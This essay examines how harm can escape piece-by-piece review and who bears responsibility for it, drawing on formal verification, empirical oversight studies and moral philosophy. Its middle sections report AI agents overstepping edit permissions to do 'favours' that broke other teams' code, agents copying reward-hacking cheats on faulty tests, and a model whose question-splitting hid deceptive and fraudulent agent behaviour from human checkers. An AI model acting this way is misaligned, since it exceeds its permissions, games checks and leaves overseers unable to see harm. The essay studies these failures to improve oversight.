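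Labels let the checkers tell a line from a ring. On a line, each checker gets a number equal to its distance from one end. The checker numbered 0 confirms that it has only one neighbour. Every other checker confirms that one neighbour has the next lower number and that the other neighbour, if there is one, has the next higher. On a ring, every possible numbering fails somewhere, because the checker with the lowest number either has no neighbour with a lower one or is numbered 0 and has two neighbours. The checkers therefore don't need to trust whoever assigned the labels. For a million checkers, each label needs only about 20 binary digits.

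The running total at the water plant plays a similar role, since it carries a small amount of information about the whole from one reviewer to the next. Other properties require much more information. To confirm that a network is symmetrical, for example, each checker needs roughly a map of the entire network, so everyone is checking the whole and splitting the task saves no work. Local certification also starts from an exactly defined property, such as being a line, whereas people who ask whether a plan is harmful seldom have an exact definition.

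The planner could instead split the question by kind of harm. One reviewer might follow the contaminant through all the changes, for example, while another follows the cost to households. Each would see only a small part of every piece, but this is a good way to catch harm that accumulates across pieces. The list of harms may still have gaps, and a harm may arise from a combination of effects that different reviewers are following.

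According to Rushby's *Composition of Critical Properties*, the American aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses other components only as part of an aircraft or engine, because it has to examine how they interact. Rushby adds that this approach is becoming ruinously expensive. Guidance for autonomous systems is less settled. In *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to manage interactions so that they don't cause unsafe behaviour, but the entry on how to demonstrate this reads "To be determined".

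### Stating what each piece needs from the others

Software engineers have a more systematic answer, called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each component, they write down what it needs from the rest of the system and what they can promise if those needs are met. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) writes this as ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩, which means that whenever component *M* is part of a system that satisfies assumption *A*, the system also has property *P*. Suppose one engineer proves ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩, and another proves that *M*₂ satisfies *A* without assuming anything about the rest of the system. Then the system made of *M*₁ and *M*₂ has property *P*, although nobody examined the two together.

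This method could have protected the tenants in the housing-benefit example. The reviewer of the form knew that employers take about a month, and could have written, "Tenants entitled to the benefit can return a complete form if they have at least 35 days." The letter gave them 21 days, so a clerk who compared the two numbers would have found the fault without reading either document in full.

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that such methods work best when components affect one another through few channels. People must also be able to state the desired property exactly. A deadline meets both conditions, but the tone of a letter probably does not.

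Two components may each promise to behave well provided that the other does. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, point out that the obvious way to write such a promise contains a loophole, because a component may break its promise first as long as its surroundings break theirs later. They instead require each component to keep its promise at least one step longer than its surroundings keep theirs. Neither component can then fail first, so neither fails. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies mutual promises to AI agents, each of which may rely on all the others to meet their obligations.

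The main difficulty is working out the assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that engineers traditionally wrote them by hand, which limited the method's use. Their program finds them by proposing an assumption, looking for a case in which it fails, and revising it. Rushby, in *Composing Safe Systems*, explains why the task is hard for people. Designers who work on two components without knowing about each other need foresight or luck for one component's guarantees to match what the other requires. Lamport, in *Composition*, called the whole approach of deducing a system's properties from those of its separate processes "rather silly".

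Evidence on whether the effort is worthwhile is mixed. *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008) tried every way of dividing each of a set of software systems in two. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than a check of the whole could in only a few cases, and those systems were only slightly larger. The system in *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) combined AI agents with a conventional checking program and treated each function's contract as an assumption and a guarantee. It found bugs in real device drivers too large to check whole. The 2026 result is more relevant to AI work that is too large to check at once, although driver code has far more exact requirements than a hospital plan.

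Researchers have begun to write such contracts for AI agents based on language models. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation and requires the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. But *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found no general method for verifying groups of agents from their parts, and describes contracts for agents whose outputs vary from run to run as an open challenge.

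The product-set argument also applies to contracts. Once the planner has fixed them, reviewers test each piece against its own contract, so the approved set is again a product. At the water plant, a natural contract would be "adds at most 0.2, provided the other five add at most 1.0 between them", which is the same as the original budget. The planner can allow some safe work that these contracts would reject by revising them, perhaps allowing one change 0.5 after learning that the others need little, but someone has to compare the needs of all the pieces first.

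Contracts can also reveal some omissions. If the person copying the dental practice's appointments assumes that someone has removed duplicate records, but no one has promised to remove them, the missing task becomes visible before the move. Contracts would not reveal the missing reminder calls, because patients need the calls but none of the three pieces depends on them.

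## What studies of piece-by-piece checking found

The housing-benefit renewal and the water plant are invented examples, but researchers have measured how well people and AI models check actual work in pieces. In most of these studies, a failure means only a wrong answer or a broken program. Most of the evidence is about whether anyone notices that the whole is wrong, with much less about whether anyone takes responsibility for it.

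### What people miss when they see one step

In 2020 Ought tested a version of factored cognition, which it had proposed two years earlier, on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between the sexes. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. Another expert who had read the review added quotations that might undermine each step.

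Each judge saw one step without the review or the rest of the argument, so nobody judged the argument as a whole. A judge might read the main claim and the smaller claims under it, and estimate how likely the main claim would be if all the smaller ones were true. Another judge might read one of the smaller claims with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged every step. Ought combined their estimates into one number, and the step passed if that number was above a threshold. Under a weakest-link rule, the main claim passed only if every step did.

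Ought analysed 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so people could not simply guess the answers. On the full arguments, which had two levels and about four steps each, the method approved 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of approved claims that were true) was 0.91, its recall (the share of true claims that it approved) was 0.42, and its overall accuracy was 0.69.

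These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates after seeing the data. The best setting took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and failed the step if that estimate was below 23 per cent, which in effect let the most sceptical judge decide. When Ought instead used the 25th-percentile estimate and required it to exceed 50 per cent, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median estimate and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim without reading it.

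The results were so sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate of the probability that a false claim was true was usually above 50 per cent.

Ought then examined nine false claims that passed when the threshold was 50 per cent. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. The smaller claims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None established that the politics caused this excitement, and the reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert who opposed the claim could not point out the gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation cannot show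 that something is absent.

Most of these failures look like ordinary mistakes rather than emergent harm as defined here, because the judge had the main claim and the smaller claims side by side and could have noticed the gap. Ought also blamed the complexity of the steps in eight of the nine cases, so smaller steps or better training might have helped.

Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three of the nine false approvals. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only the quotations had good reason to believe the claim. Elsewhere the review made clear that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought describes such claims as more than 60 per cent likely given the quotation alone and less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review.

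Judges who saw only fragments also rejected sound claims. In half of the 12 cases that Ought examined, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review praised a film in a long paragraph describing the small cruelties its heroine puts up with. The paragraph was favourable only when read as a whole, so no short quotation could support the claim.

The experiment tested only whether people see that something is wrong, since no judge was responsible for the final verdict. It was also small and exploratory. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Ought could not show that two levels of argument worked better than one.

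A larger OpenAI study the following year, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People who had not read the book rated or compared the model's attempts at each part, judging them only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of the model's own earlier summaries.

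Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books instead would have cost more than 50 times as much for each training example. To evaluate the finished summaries, they paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020. These readers gave the whole summaries significantly lower scores than other raters gave any of the separate parts. A little over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people.

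Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to errors that build up from one level to the next. Many of these were probably ordinary mistakes, and the study doesn't measure how many came from splitting the text. One error that did come from the split involves a passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage does not, and the model summarised it as a marriage proposal. A reviewer with only the passage could reasonably approve that summary. The reviewer one level up would see the proposal in the text being summarised and have no reason to doubt it.

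Splitting a book into parts can also lose a theme that no single passage contains. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that grows through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so a theme that any reader of the book would notice can disappear from the final summary. Here too the study is about seeing the fault, not about responsibility for it. Finding these faults required having read the book, so the people who rated the parts could not have found them by working harder.

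Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody now has to summarise one this way. The same losses can still affect work too large for a model to read at once.

### When a model chooses the questions

By 2026, models outperformed ordinary people on many of the tasks that people were supposed to check, so researchers began to ask whether a person and a model together can still do better than either alone, a result they call human-AI complementarity. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people questions about facts, expert knowledge, long texts and deception. The model they used, GPT-5-mini, was about 19 percentage points more accurate than the participants.

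The best method for choosing between the person's answer and the model's reached 69.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.9 per cent for the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

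Xu and colleagues also tried splitting the questions on which the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine sub-questions, answered them, and stated its confidence in each answer. Xu and colleagues then asked people to answer the sub-questions on which its confidence was below 80 per cent, about a fifth of the total. Finally, GPT-5-mini combined all the answers into one.

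The table gives the number of correct answers on the 122 test questions. Where several people answered the same question, it counts the majority answer.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | Model alone | Split between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up facts | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Understanding long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
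| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Splitting questions into sub-questions worked best for facts that people could look up separately, such as when a politician took office and what else happened that year. On long stories, splitting did better than people working alone, but the model sent people almost no sub-questions, so the result was almost entirely the model's work. The science questions often required weighing several constraints together. On some of them, the model gave every sub-answer with at least 90 per cent confidence, sent none to a person, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

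The deception questions show most clearly how a split can hide a harm. In one, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 questions on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently, and sent none to a person. None of the sub-questions in either case was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

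The planner caused this harm by omission, without intent to conceal anything. People given the same questions whole got more than half of them right.

In Ought's 2020 work on film reviews, judges usually had the faulty step in front of them but failed to notice the fault. In the 2026 study, the model produced the questions and selected which ones people needed to answer, so the fault was often somewhere nobody had been asked to check. This strengthens the case for having people check how the work is divided, although participants in the study were not asked to do this.

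The study was small, with only 17 deception questions, and its participants were not experts. Xu and colleagues used one fairly small model and one way of splitting the work. They suggest telling the planner when a question is about deception, which would probably help, but only if someone already knows what kind of harm to look for. Like the film and book studies, this one tested whether people see a fault, and it did not make anyone responsible for finding one.

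### When agents work on parts of one job

Agents that share files or messages also react to one another, which can cause harm that the planner didn't build into the division of work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put pairs of agents to work on shared code. Each agent had its own task and could edit only its own files. To change the other agent's files, it had to ask a reviewer, who approved only changes that would not harm anyone else. After two tasks, the reviewer became unavailable.

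Suppose Alice needs a change to a file that Bob owns. Bob can make the change but gains nothing from it, and the instructions say that such changes go through the reviewer. If Bob makes the change anyway, Choudhury and colleagues call it a favour. Some tasks contained a trap, in which the obvious change would break a service owned by an absent team that could not object. There was always a safe way to make the change.

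Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8 per cent of the runs, and in 95 per cent of runs in a version based on real open-source projects. Of the favours on trap tasks, 43.7 per cent broke the absent team's service. The rate ranged from at most 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which often found the safe alternative, to as high as 75.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. About half of all favours came from agents that had read a request addressed only to the reviewer and stepped in unasked. Agents explicitly refused in only 1.4 per cent of tasks.

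This is not quite emergent harm, because nobody had checked the changes. The only remaining safeguard was the rule about who could edit which file, and the agents obeyed it. They took over the reviewer's job of getting changes made, but often did not protect other teams, which was also part of that job.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies on one of the models, GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks, but the share that did harm stayed at about 44 per cent. Telling them to edit only what their own task required ended the favours but left the blocked agents unable to finish their work, the same trade-off as at the water plant.

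Two other remedies help to separate seeing a harm from taking responsibility for it. By default, the agents did not know that they had damaged anything. When they received reports after each task showing which change had broken another team's tests, the share of harmful favours on trap tasks fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, even though favours became more common. This suggests that much of the harm occurred because agents did not see it. A penalty for harming the absent team, which comes closer to holding agents responsible, reduced the share to 24.1 per cent. But an agent also learns from a penalty that it has done damage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the incentive from that of the information.

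Approval can also change how other agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy that test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. Among agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their colleagues' code, and an automatic check had labelled each entry accepted or rejected. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

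Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right: agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they learn a method that works from the record. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. The drop is consistent with the first explanation, and the copying that remained is consistent with the second.

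Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat they saw had no label, but 82 per cent did when the record listed it as accepted.

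In these results, one mistaken approval made many later failures more likely, whereas estimates of how errors add up in piece-by-piece checking usually assume that the pieces fail independently. A team might avoid some of these failures by hiding rejected work from other agents, but Vaid did not test that.

Of these studies, Vaid's comes closest to testing forward-looking responsibility. The agents could find out that the test was faulty, and they had instructions for what to do about it. Most agents that saw an accepted cheat did not follow those instructions, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments did not test whether agents notice harm to anyone outside the team, or address who should answer for it. All the tasks were programming problems, one model supplied most of the agents, and Vaid planted the original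 cheat in most of the experiments.

An innocent error can spread in a similar way if other agents rely on it. In *HARP*, Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-agent finance system both normally and after tampering with part of it. They scored how much each agent's output changed, then divided the total change by the change in the targeted agents. When they targeted one agent, the ratio averaged 3.91, so the other agents together changed almost three times as much as the targeted one.

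In three other settings, which mostly involved several targeted agents, the ratio was between 1.47 and 1.64. Targeting more agents moves more of the change into the denominator, so these ratios don't mean the disturbances were milder. The ratio can never be below 1, and some of the change may be ordinary variation in a model's wording. The agents also ran on gpt-4o-mini, an old model by 2026. The ratio measures how far a disturbance travels, not whether anyone sees the harm or takes responsibility for it.

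### Checking agents in a biology laboratory

Experiments usually have a known right answer, but people who supervise agents at work often don't have one. In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh. It describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way other scientists would accept. Passi and Singh distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it beforehand through instructions and limits.

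In the auditing case, an agent had to use videos of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. Its results were within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to be typical, but the same method could have given a badly wrong answer with a different one, so checking the final result is not always enough either.

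Reviewing the steps can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and understanding how they reached the answer would have required reading 7,230 words.

The monitoring case comes closer to emergent harm. An agent had to align data on the speed of a fly's leg with data on when the fly was walking, to classify whether the leg was on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. Each file can be correct by its own convention, but if the agent combines them without adjusting, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. One of the scientists checked that the analysis matched the animal by plotting the left and right legs, which should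 alternate when a fly walks. Such a plot catches some faults quickly, but the legs could still alternate if every label were one frame off.

The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions when steering the agent. With brief instructions, the agent had to fill in the method on its own and did slightly worse. Detailed instructions risked giving away the solution, and only someone who knew the method well could write them.

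The fieldwork is evidence about noticing faults, but it covers only a few cases from one laboratory whose staff were looking for agents' mistakes. We cannot tell from it how often such faults occur or how many a busier team would catch. Passi and Singh argue, but do not test, that companies often make users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the knowledge, view of the work or control needed to prevent them. These users become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that others helped cause.

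Passi and Singh want the builders of agents and the organisations that use them to share the responsibility instead. Builders would make it easy to trace each part of a result to the steps that produced it. Organisations would decide in advance who can halt an agent or order it to redo its work, and would give those people the time, training and authority to do so.

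## Which people in the chain can be held responsible

Passi and Singh propose sharing responsibility between builders and organisations, which requires a way to tell who deserves which part. Thompson uses two criteria. Under the causal criterion, a person's act or omission must be among the causes of the outcome. Under the volitional criterion, the person must not have acted out of ignorance or compulsion. We can use the causal criterion only to identify candidates for blame, but the volitional criterion also helps us decide how much blame they deserve, since ignorance and compulsion come in degrees.

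A person can be a cause without being the main one. Thompson gives the example of an oil company executive who contributed less to a spill than the rig workers did. If the executive neglected a duty to prevent spills, we may still reasonably call that neglect one of the most important causes.

### When no single contribution was necessary

The usual test for whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test in cases about injuries. It works for the housing-benefit renewal. Each of the three approvals was a cause, because the tenants would have kept their benefit if the letter had allowed 35 days, if the form had not required a certificate, or if the software had kept incomplete files open.

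The test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needed. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. The forest would have burnt without the match, and also without the lightning, so the test implies that neither caused the fire.

It also fails at the water plant, where six changes each added 0.3 mg/l of a contaminant and together raised the level from 0.8 to 2.6 mg/l, above the limit of 2.0. Removing any one change would still have left the level at 2.3, so no single change was necessary to exceed the limit. No single change would have exceeded it alone, either.

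*Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) discusses a 1904 American case with the same pattern. Twenty-six mill owners had each discharged a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, but the combined sewage produced a stench that made a property downstream useless. The court concluded that no single defendant had caused the injury, but that all of them together had.

Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") generalizes this verdict. Under this test, a condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an earlier version in 1959, and Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's an improvement.

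The plant's cheaper filter and any four of the other five changes together raise the level to 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.3, which is over the limit. Without the filter, those four raise it only to 0.8 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.0, which is not over the limit. The filter was necessary for that set to be sufficient to exceed the limit, so under the test it was a cause. The same calculation works for the other five changes and for the approvals that let them through.

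Wright's test gives only a yes or no answer. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure the degree of responsibility by how close an act came to being decisive. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes is decisive and has a degree of 1.

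For the filter, *k* is 1. If the plant had dropped one other change, the filter would have determined whether the level was 2.3 or 2.0. The filter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each of the other five changes has the same degree. The six degrees add up to 3, so they cannot be shares of a fixed amount of blame.

Splitting the work more finely lowers these numbers without reducing the harm. Suppose the planner had divided the same work into a hundred changes of 0.018 mg/l each. The level would still reach 2.6, but 67 changes would be enough to break the limit, so *k* would be 33 and each change's degree would fall to 1/34. An integrator who applied all the changes without adding them up would have a degree of 1 in both versions, because that person alone could have kept the water within the limit.

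Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, since the only voter in an election scores 1 and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election. They also note that American injury law often ignores such degrees, and that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because someone else also caused the injury.

They calculate blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. Suppose a reviewer at the plant reasonably thought there was a one in ten chance that all six changes would go ahead, and that otherwise no more than four would. The reviewer's degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. If the instructions had listed all six changes and their sizes, the degree of blame would be 1/2, even if the reviewer had not read the instructions, provided we judge people by what they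 should have known.

### What each person should have known

Nearly everyone in the chain meets the causal criterion, so most of the differences in their responsibility come from the volitional one. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive is negligent if the kind of mistake a subordinate made was likely, even if the executive could not have been expected to foresee what that particular subordinate would do. If a drilling crew has strong incentives to finish quickly, for example, a competent executive expects it to neglect safety somewhere. Thompson adds that the standard should depend partly on how much is at stake, so someone who splits up decisions about housing should take more care than someone who splits up a newsletter.

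The reviewer of the housing-benefit form has a good excuse, because the deadline was in another document and the reviewer's instructions didn't call for asking about it. The reviewers at the water plant have a weaker excuse. They knew the plant had a single margin of 1.2 mg/l, so they had some reason to ask who else was using it. If nobody could tell them, they could have said so when they approved the changes.

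The **planner** bears more responsibility. The planner of the renewal may not have known that employers take a month to issue a certificate, but a deadline in one document often clashes with a requirement in another, and the planner decided whether anyone would see both. Thompson's standard doesn't require the planner to have foreseen this particular clash, only that such clashes happen and that the split would hide them. This stretches the standard a little, because Thompson had subordinates' mistakes in mind and no reviewer made one here. But his reason, that competent people guard against familiar patterns of failure, still applies.

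Planners do not have to prevent every interaction between pieces. A planner who keeps closely related pieces together, or has someone compare them, has taken a reasonable precaution and has a good excuse if a more unusual interaction gets through. That excuse is not available to a planner who isolates the reviewers and does nothing else to catch interactions.

The **integrator**'s only fault may be failing to look, but an omission can also be a cause. Wright imagines a chain that should hold 200 pounds. Bob neglects it until a rusty link can hold only 150, and then Carol, who knows only the original limit, hangs 220 pounds on it. Both contributed to the break, although Bob's part was passive. At the water plant, adding up the six increases would have taken a minute, so an integrator who did not know the total was negligent.

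The integrator of the renewal had a harder task, because testing whether software runs does not involve reading a letter and a form for their meaning. The integrator may also have had no authority to delay the release. Thompson advises against taking "I had no choice" literally, because officials who say it usually mean that they did not choose the options they had, so we should ask what those options were. This integrator could probably have reported that nobody had checked what would happen to tenants.

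The **organisation** that deploys the system chose the planner, set the timetable and decided whether anyone would check the work as a whole. Thompson thinks we can fine or condemn an organisation without first settling whether it is a moral agent. But if we blame only the organisation, we treat its members as all equally guilty or all innocent, and some of them will bear the consequences anyway. So we should also look for the managers who approved the arrangement. They can claim they didn't know about the deadline, but they can hardly claim they didn't know that nobody was checking the work as a whole.

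### Three excuses

A reviewer who says "I saw only my part" is pleading ignorance, and that plea often succeeds. It fails if the reviewer preferred not to know more or ignored a sign of trouble within that part. It does not help the planner or the managers, because they decided what the reviewer would see.

"Someone else would have approved it" is a worse excuse. Thompson points out that it shifts responsibility to other people who can each say the same thing, so if it excused one person it would excuse everyone. The essay *Who is responsible* adds that people could then clear themselves of any crime by recruiting one more accomplice than they needed. The excuse also fails under the NESS test, because the test counts only conditions that were actually present, and the other colleague never approved the piece.

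*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) explains why people can be responsible for a harm even when their excuse that they could not have prevented it is true. Two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and the second would have fired whatever the first did. The first sniper could not have saved the victim, but could have avoided being a cause of the death. Braham and van Hees hold people responsible if they were a cause of the harm and had a reasonable alternative that would have made them less likely to be a cause. A driver who gives up a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the robbery in which the thief then uses it, because the driver had no reasonable alternative.

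By this standard, a reviewer who knows that a piece will do harm should refuse it even if a colleague will then let it through. But Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows which combinations of actions lead to which outcomes. Reviewers who see only one piece usually don't know this, so their account does not show that these reviewers are to blame for emergent harm.

The excuse that a later check would catch a problem depends on what the reviewer had reason to believe about that check. Reviewers can reasonably leave the total to the integrator if the integrator's written duties include adding up the contaminant. If they only suppose that somebody is doing it, they are making the same assumption as the captains who trusted the Vincennes, and the integrator may be relying on them. A planner who never tells people what the other checks cover should expect them to rely on each other in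 this way, so by Thompson's standard the planner bears much of the responsibility.

### Contributions too small to notice

A reviewer might also object that one approval made no real difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't feel the difference from any single turn, but is in severe pain by the end. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

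Parfit thinks these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly. In his view, we should ask both whether our act does harm by itself and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), replied that the case cannot be as Parfit describes it. If the victim feels fine at the start and terrible at the end, some turn of the switch must make a difference that the victim would report. No torturer knows which turn that will be, so each risks causing a noticeable harm, and we can condemn them for taking that risk. Julia Nefsky objected the same year that the boundary between one level of pain and the next may be too vague for any single turn to cross it.

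Kagan's reasoning fits the water plant, where there is an exact limit and the fifth change exceeds it. Parfit's principle is more useful when harm builds up without a clear threshold, for example when several departments each give a hospital's nurses a little more paperwork.

Braham and van Hees report that Johnson and Sinnott-Armstrong do not think taking a fuel-hungry car out for fun on a Sunday makes someone responsible for global warming. For Braham and van Hees, responsibility depends partly on whether the driver had a reasonable alternative, so they can treat a pleasure trip differently from driving a woman in labour to hospital.

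Parfit's torturers know what they are doing together, but a reviewer who sees one of a hundred small changes may not know that the other 99 exist, and is then much less to blame. If the planner tells the reviewers how many similar changes there are, they can no longer plead ignorance, but they have a chance to prevent the harm.

### Blame that falls short of the harm

Even after we apply all these tests, individual faults can add up to less than the damage, as Thompson conceded. In the housing-benefit case, the worst fault may be the planner's failure to keep two documents together, while many tenants lose money they need for rent.

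In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) calls this sort of mismatch, in which our theories let us assign less responsibility than we strongly feel someone should bear, a "responsibility gap". If a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, there is no gap, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be responsible. But the tenants lost their benefit under rules that people had approved, and it seems reasonable to want someone to answer for that.

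Describing the outcome more precisely can help us find who is responsible. Thompson observes that we may find nobody who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but may well find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the renewal, the planner may be responsible for separating the letter from the form, and a manager for releasing the result without having it checked as a whole. Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility, because different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. But some ways of making decisions may leave no one responsible.

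Knowing who was responsible for which part helps even if nobody is punished. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to name individuals. The commission reported that "information was not shared", but a reformer cannot learn from this whose job to change. Thompson's remedy includes new offices to oversee how an organisation is designed. Even with individuals named and these offices in place, the past faults still do not add up to the harm.

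### When one of the contributors is an AI

When models take over the planning, reviewing and combining, the worry about losing control of the machine returns. Matthias raised this worry in *The responsibility gap* about machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what they will do. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot close.

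One of his examples, which Da Silva quotes, is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers make it very unlikely to miss a cancer but take much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause patients serious financial and emotional trouble. By Thompson's standard, this is a poor example of a responsibility gap, because the designers knew their design would probably cause false alarms, even though they could not predict which healthy patients would get them.

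The same reply applies to many failures of AI planners and reviewers. Xu and colleagues have shown a model leaving deception out of its sub-questions, so a manager who lets a similar model plan a review without anyone checking how it divided the work cannot call that kind of omission unforeseeable. Matthias's argument is strongest for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect.

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed AI gap is one of two older problems. Which one depends on what sort of agent we take the AI to be, as Llorca Albareda (2024) set out in a summary. If the AI cannot bear responsibility, whether or not it counts as a moral agent in some weaker sense, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. If it can, we should understand it as a responsible collective agent, much as some philosophers understand companies. Llorca Albareda grants that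 AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as large datasets and training criteria, and that its wide use increases the effects.

If models cannot bear responsibility, this account of the chain of planner, reviewers and integrator is convincing. It implies that we should look for the people who trained the model, chose it for the role and decided what it would see. But it reduces one problem to another without solving it. Those people may each have made only a small mistake, or none, and the shortfall that Thompson described remains.

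Using models can also make it easier to tell who is responsible. Suppose a manager at the water plant replaces the six human reviewers with six copies of one model and gives them all a threshold of 0.4 mg/l. No single copy's approval is necessary for the harm, just as no single person's was. But the manager's choice of threshold is necessary, because a threshold of 0.2 mg/l would have stopped all six changes. That choice meets the ordinary but-for test, so the manager has a degree of responsibility of 1.

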